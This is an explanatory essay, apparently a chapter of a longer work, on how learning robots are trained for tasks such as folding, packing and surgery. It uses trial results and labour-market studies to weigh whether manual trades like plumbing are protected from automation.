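Image editors can send their work anywhere online, but plumbers have to repair a pipe where it is. To replace a plumber, a robot would have to reach the leak and work on it without making it worse. Factories have used robots for decades, mostly to repeat one programmed movement on parts that always arrive in the same position. Newer robots learn their movements from examples and practice, as image models learn to edit, so they can cope with some variation, such as a shirt that is crumpled differently each time.

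### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

To teach a robot to fold a shirt, a person first steers its arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a robot, which has two arms, simple pinching grippers and three cameras. The paper comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for robots.

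The model learns to predict the next short stretch of movement from the current images and an instruction in words. Amin and colleagues train the part that predicts movement much as developers train an image generator, but with recorded movements instead of pictures. When the robot is working, its computer starts with random noise and removes it until a movement is left.

A model that only copies can at best match its examples, and people are slower and clumsier when they steer a robot than when they use their own hands. So the robot also practises. It attempts the task on its own, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. From these marks, a second network learns to estimate how many steps the robot still needs from any point in the task. The training program can then score each stretch of movement:

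$$A = n_{\text{before}} - n_{\text{after}} - N,$$

where $n$ is the estimated number of steps still needed and $N$ is the number of steps the robot took. If the estimate falls from 60 to 40 over ten steps, the robot made 20 steps' worth of progress and $A$ is 10. If it falls only to 55, $A$ is −5.

The program labels each movement "good" if $A$ is above a threshold for that task and "bad" otherwise, then trains the model on all the movements and their labels. When the robot is working, the model always receives the "good" label, so it favours the kind of movement that saved time. Failed attempts are also useful, because they show the model which movements go with the "bad" label.

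### One mistake in a hundred steps

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. The robot would finish $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of its jobs. At 99.9% per step, it would finish $0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$.

Robots that learn only by copying people are especially prone to ruining the job after one mistake. Demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. A robot that grips a sleeve slightly too low sees a picture unlike any in its examples, predicts the next movement badly, and ends up further off. Researchers call this compounding error. If a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task, it spends about one step off course if it always recovers immediately, but an average of 37 if it never recovers.

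Recovering from mistakes is as valuable as avoiding them. A robot that errs on one step in 100 but recovers from nine mistakes in ten has an effective error rate of one in 1,000, so it finishes about 90% of 100-step jobs. Amin and colleagues therefore have an expert watch some practice attempts and take over when the robot gets into trouble. The expert's corrections give the robot examples of recovery, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

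### Why plumbing leaves no files

Developers can collect before-and-after files from image edits, but a plumbing repair produces at most a video, which doesn't show how hard the plumber turned the wrench.

Surgery has the same problem, even though surgeons film many operations. Keyhole operations put a camera inside the patient, but when surgeons hold the instruments themselves, their hand movements are not recorded. Surgical robots do log movement, but regulations and the robots' manufacturers often keep researchers from using the logs of real operations, according to *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

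One solution is to work out the instrument's movement from the video. Chen and colleagues' software does this by adjusting a 3D model of the instrument until it matches the one on film. Its position estimates were off by an average of 6.3 mm for a needle holder and 9.5 mm for scissors, which are large errors when the target is a duct.

The other solution is to put sensors on the tool. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons in South Korea removed the appendixes of live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, each carrying a small battery-powered logger. The logger measures the instrument's tilt, its insertion depth and how wide its jaws are open. The depth readings were accurate to 1.4 mm. The team collected 849 usable recordings from four rabbits, most of them rehearsals of the cut without electric current.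 The recordings total 135 minutes, an average of less than ten seconds each.

Good recordings also depend on aligning the sensors' readings in time. In an early version of the logger, the depth reading lagged the tilt reading by about a third of a second. A model that Yee and colleagues trained without correcting for the lag lifted the organ in 19% of simulated attempts, compared with 81% after the correction. The uncorrected model's predictions had matched the recordings slightly better, so a developer who checked only against recordings would have chosen the worse model.

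A similar logger could go on a plumber's wrench, and money could solve much of the shortage of training data. Physical Intelligence started from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. At $30 an hour, 50,000 hours would cost $1.5 million, which is little for a well-funded company. Other firms get recordings as a by-product of work they already sell. When a packing robot gets stuck in a customer's warehouse, a remote worker takes over, and the correction becomes training data. Physical Intelligence says that by late 2025 its researchers were also studying how robots can learn from videos of people doing a task with their own hands.

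A plumber can still refuse to wear the sensors, or can ask for a share of the proceeds. That is an advantage over the Reddit editors, who had already posted their work when researchers collected it. A plumber employed by a firm has less choice, much like the editors whose brush strokes Pixelz logs.

### Espresso, boxes and a stool

Amin and colleagues gave their robot 200 seconds to make a double espresso without spilling or dropping anything, 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or shorts, and ten minutes to assemble and stack a cardboard box. After practice, it succeeded about 90% of the time or more on each task. It did worse on a wider range of laundry, which the team measured with one of the hardest garments, a button-up shirt. On that task and on espresso, practice roughly halved the failures and more than doubled successes per hour.

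The robot needed fewer practice attempts than image models do, but they were slow to collect. In the box task, each of two rounds took 960 attempts, and an expert stepped in during 360 of them. At up to ten minutes per attempt, each round took up to 160 hours of robot time. In another test, the robot kept folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, raised its success rate to 97%.

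Robots can practise faster if many of them share what they learn. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 identical two-armed robots that worked on the same task and pooled their attempts. When one robot failed, the software searched the other robots' successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure, then trained the shared model more heavily on what the successful robots had done there. The robots had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections, and they needed no new ones at this stage. The team then tested the model 120 times per task on two robots that had not taken part.

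| Task | Robots practising | Success before shared practice | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two flowers and a leaf in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger, then unplug and put away a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Fix two screws in a stool with a screwdriver | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone and four accessories, then close the box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

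Packing the phone has six main steps, so the robot's success rate per step rose from about 96% to 99.7%. At two and a half minutes per box, it would pack about 190 boxes in an eight-hour shift and still spoil about three. Because it was tested only 120 times, its true success rate per box could be as low as 94%, which would mean about 11 spoiled boxes per shift.

Of the five tasks, the stool is the closest to a manual trade, and it has the lowest score. If fixing two screws succeeds 93.3% of the time, a cabinet with 20 screws would be assembled correctly about half the time ($0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$), unless someone stepped in. The stool also stood on a table in front of the robot, and people put the parts back after every attempt.

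The robots beat the people they were compared with by an average of 16.7 percentage points, but those people were steering the same robots by remote control. The remote operators failed at one phone box in four, and a packer working by hand would presumably fail less often. The comparison shows that robots can do better than the people who taught them, which matters for how much they can improve with practice, but it doesn't show that they are better than the workers they might replace.

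Fleet size mattered a great deal. With eight robots, shared practice left the model worse at the stool and the phone box than it had been at the start. With 96, the model reached its best result, even though some robot in the fleet broke down or lost its connection every 22 minutes on average. Large firms can afford fleets of that size. A small plumbing business can't, but it wouldn't need one if it could rent a model trained on someone else's fleet.

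Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model that performs a wide range of tasks and shows the first signs of combining skills to do things it never practised, such as using an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. According to The Decoder, the company reports that this model matches its specialised 2025 models on laundry, espresso and boxes. The model also succeeded in 80% of attempts to fold T-shirts on a type of industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting other firms upload their own recordings and adapt its models to their robots.

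### Gallbladders and appendixes

Surgery is one of the most skilled manual jobs. Almost a quarter of American operations already use robots, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), but a surgeon controls every movement the robot makes.

A group at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal without human help. *SRT-H* (Finn and colleagues, July 2025) reports that the robot completed its steps on eight out of eight organs taken from pigs. Iversen (2025), in *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos*, counts 17 tasks in the sequence, including finding the ducts, placing clips and cutting. One model takes in images of the scene and produces instructions in words, including corrections, and a second model turns them into movement. This design is another way to stop errors from compounding.

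Eight successes in a row are not conclusive, because a robot that failed on three in ten gallbladders would still achieve that about 6% of the time ($0.7^8 \approx 0.06$). The robot was also slower than a surgeon, according to Electronics360. News reports said it had learned by watching videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. Those videos came with recordings of the instruments' movements, which nearly all other surgical videos lack.

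Chen and colleagues, also at Johns Hopkins, therefore tested whether ordinary surgical video could help train robots. They trained models to pick up a needle and to cut the duct or artery of a gallbladder, and tested each model 20 times in each setting. Adding video with estimated movements raised the average success rate at cutting by 42 percentage points on pig tissue with normal anatomy and by 23 points where the ducts lay in unusual positions. At picking up the needle, doubling the number of demonstrations on a practice pad helped slightly on the pad but made the models worse on real tissue. The team says that even with the extra video, success on real tissue still had much room to improve.

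That result applies directly to plumbing. A firm that records 1,000 perfect repairs on a workshop bench may get a robot that is excellent at repairs on that bench. To work in customers' bathrooms, the robot needs recordings from many bathrooms, including some where an earlier plumber did something unusual.

The South Korean team's robot completed the appendectomy in three of four live rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds each time from the first approach to the cut with electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it began, and a surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation. A surgeon placed the instruments. The surgeon also told the robot when to go on to the next phase, because the software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon only a quarter of the time.

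Better robot hardware does not remove the need for human skill. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes how humanoid robots at the bedside removed the gallbladders of two live pigs while a senior surgeon steered them from a console throughout. The robots replaced nobody, although remote steering could let a surgeon operate on a patient in another town.

### Paid robots with a person on call

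Some learning robots already do paid work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two firms that use its models. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses. Both firms have remote staff who take over when a robot gets stuck. Ultra reports completing a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. In February 2026, it said it was moving towards having hundreds of robots in use.

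If 96.4% is the share of working time a robot runs unaided, each robot needs about 17 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could look after ten robots, since two or more would need help at once only about 5% of the time, provided they don't all get stuck for the same reason. If each robot packs as much as a person does, ten packing jobs become one remote job, plus some work to stock the benches and repair the machines. Ultra chose to publicise this shift, so the robots may need more help on an ordinary day.

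The remaining job, correcting the robots remotely, may not last. Weave found that adding its own data to the model's training halved how often its staff had to step in. The remote workers' corrections therefore help reduce the need for remote workers, much as Pixelz's editors supplied the masks that trained its masking software. Because the remote workers never touch the laundry, they can work from anywhere, so they face the same wage competition as retouchers.

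A surgeon beside an anaesthetised rabbit and a remote packer at a screen supervise robots to very different degrees. In late 2026, robots that learn from practice do paid work in which a mistake crumples a shirt or delays a parcel, and someone can put it right in minutes.

### What earlier robots did to jobs

Learning robots are too new for their effect on employment to be measured, but economists have studied earlier, programmed robots closely. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets that specialised in industries adopting robots fast, such as car-making, with those that didn't, between 1990 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from that of local booms and slumps, they predicted each industry's adoption from the same industry's adoption in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2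 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

If 60% of people work, one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of people with jobs is two jobs per thousand people, so each robot reduced employment by about 3.3 jobs ($2/0.6$).

Germany has many more robots per worker than the United States, but Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found no loss of total employment there between 1994 and 2014. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), they report that manufacturing jobs did disappear where robots arrived, but that jobs in business services made up for them. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a different occupation. Young people bore the loss, because factories hired fewer of them. (The KOW Company and the American market for junior designers seem to be following a similar path.)

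These estimates are an imperfect guide to robots that learn. An engineer has to program each movement of a traditional robot and arrange the workplace around it. This is profitable only when making thousands of identical parts, so job losses were concentrated in a few industries. Ultra says its robots fit into existing workstations and do useful work within hours. If that holds for other tasks, learning robots will reach small factories, laundries and kitchens that programmed robots never reached, and these estimates will miss most of the affected workers. But each robot could also replace fewer workers, since a learning robot that moves slowly and needs help replaces less labour than a welding arm that runs continuously.

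### The building boom

For now, AI has created work for many tradespeople, who are needed to build the data centres it runs on. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, up from 212,000 in the estimate reported in June (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The 319,000 jobs equal about 4% of the roughly eight million people on American construction payrolls. Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023.

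Lichtenberg warns against subtracting one number from the other. The layoff count leaves out jobs that firms didn't refill. The construction figure is a comparison with the trend in construction as a whole, not a headcount, so people moving between sites can change it. Suppose data-centre builders and house-builders each employ 100 electricians, and ten move from houses to data centres. The gap between the two groups is now 20, although no electrician has been hired from outside the trade.

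Total American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, while specialist contractors on non-residential buildings, a group that includes electrical and plumbing firms, added 8,800 jobs. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, found that four industries connected with data centres, utilities and similar projects accounted for essentially all of the year's net job growth in construction and manufacturing. Tradespeople outside those industries have benefited little from this growth.

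Data centre construction work is also temporary. If a data centre needs 1,000 builders for two years and 100 staff afterwards, its owner has to start another one every two years to keep the builders employed. If the owner stops expanding, 900 of the 1,000 jobs disappear, even though the computers keep running. Construction jobs depend on how much firms are building, whereas the software displaces people for as long as it runs.

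The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that from 2024 to 2034 employment would grow by 9% for electricians, who held about 819,000 jobs in 2024, and by 2% for welders, but fall by 2% for machinists and tool and die makers. Machinists work in factories, where parts arrive in a known position and programmed machine tools have been taking over the cutting for decades. Electricians mostly work in buildings that other people designed and often altered.

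Few people who lose image work can move into these jobs quickly. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so a designer who started one in 2026 would qualify around 2031, and their work would depend on what firms are building then. New building work also doesn't help image workers who live far from it, such as a retoucher in Dhaka when the site is in Louisiana.

### Protected, or later in line?

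People who think the manual trades are safe usually point to the variety of places where tradespeople work, and the trials so far support this view. Robots succeed at fixed stations with familiar objects, and they do worse when the tissue, the garment or the building changes. A packing robot can also work two shifts a day at one bench, while a robot plumber would need a van, a way up the stairs and someone to let it in, so its cost would be spread over only a handful of jobs a day.

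The cost of failure is probably a stronger protection. With image editing, trying the software first pays if the chance of success $p$ times the price of the human job $H$ exceeds the cost $c$ of an attempt, because a bad picture does no harm. If a failed attempt also causes damage $D$, the condition becomes

$$pH > c + (1-p)D.$$

A $20 robot visit would be worth trying on a $200 pipe repair if it succeeded more than 10% of the time and failure did no damage. If a failed repair flooded the flat below and cost $5,000, the robot would have to succeed more than 96.5% of the time. The robots that fixed screws in a stool succeeded 93.3% of the time, which would be too low even if fixing a leaking pipe were as easy. A person who watches the robot and turns off the water in time would reduce the damage, $D$, but would also have to be paid.

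The opposing view is that all of these protections are temporary. Firms can pay to record more examples. Practice alone raised the success rate for plugging in a charger from 60% to 97.5%, and once one robot has a skill, the developer can copy it to every other robot of that type at almost no cost, whereas each apprentice has to be trained separately. Once robots pass the damage threshold of 96.5%, customers and insurers will also have less reason to insist on a person.

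Builders can also change the work to suit robots through prefabrication, as Frey and Osborne already assumed in 2013. Prefabrication works well for data centres because they repeat the same rooms and cabinets many times. The sites now hiring the most electricians may therefore be among the first where robots can do part of an electrician's work.

The evidence fits the second view better for work done in one place, such as packing, laundry and factory assembly, where robots already do paid work. No trial in the 2025 or 2026 group comes close to showing that a robot can do repairs in other people's homes. A robot would have to diagnose an unfamiliar problem, reach it, fix it and notice if the repair was failing. The rabbit trials broke down at the simpler task of recognising which phase of a known operation had begun. Apprentices may feel the change before experienced plumbers do, because much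 of an apprentice's work is fetching, holding and drilling. A contractor who rents a machine for those tasks can take on one fewer trainee without dismissing anybody.
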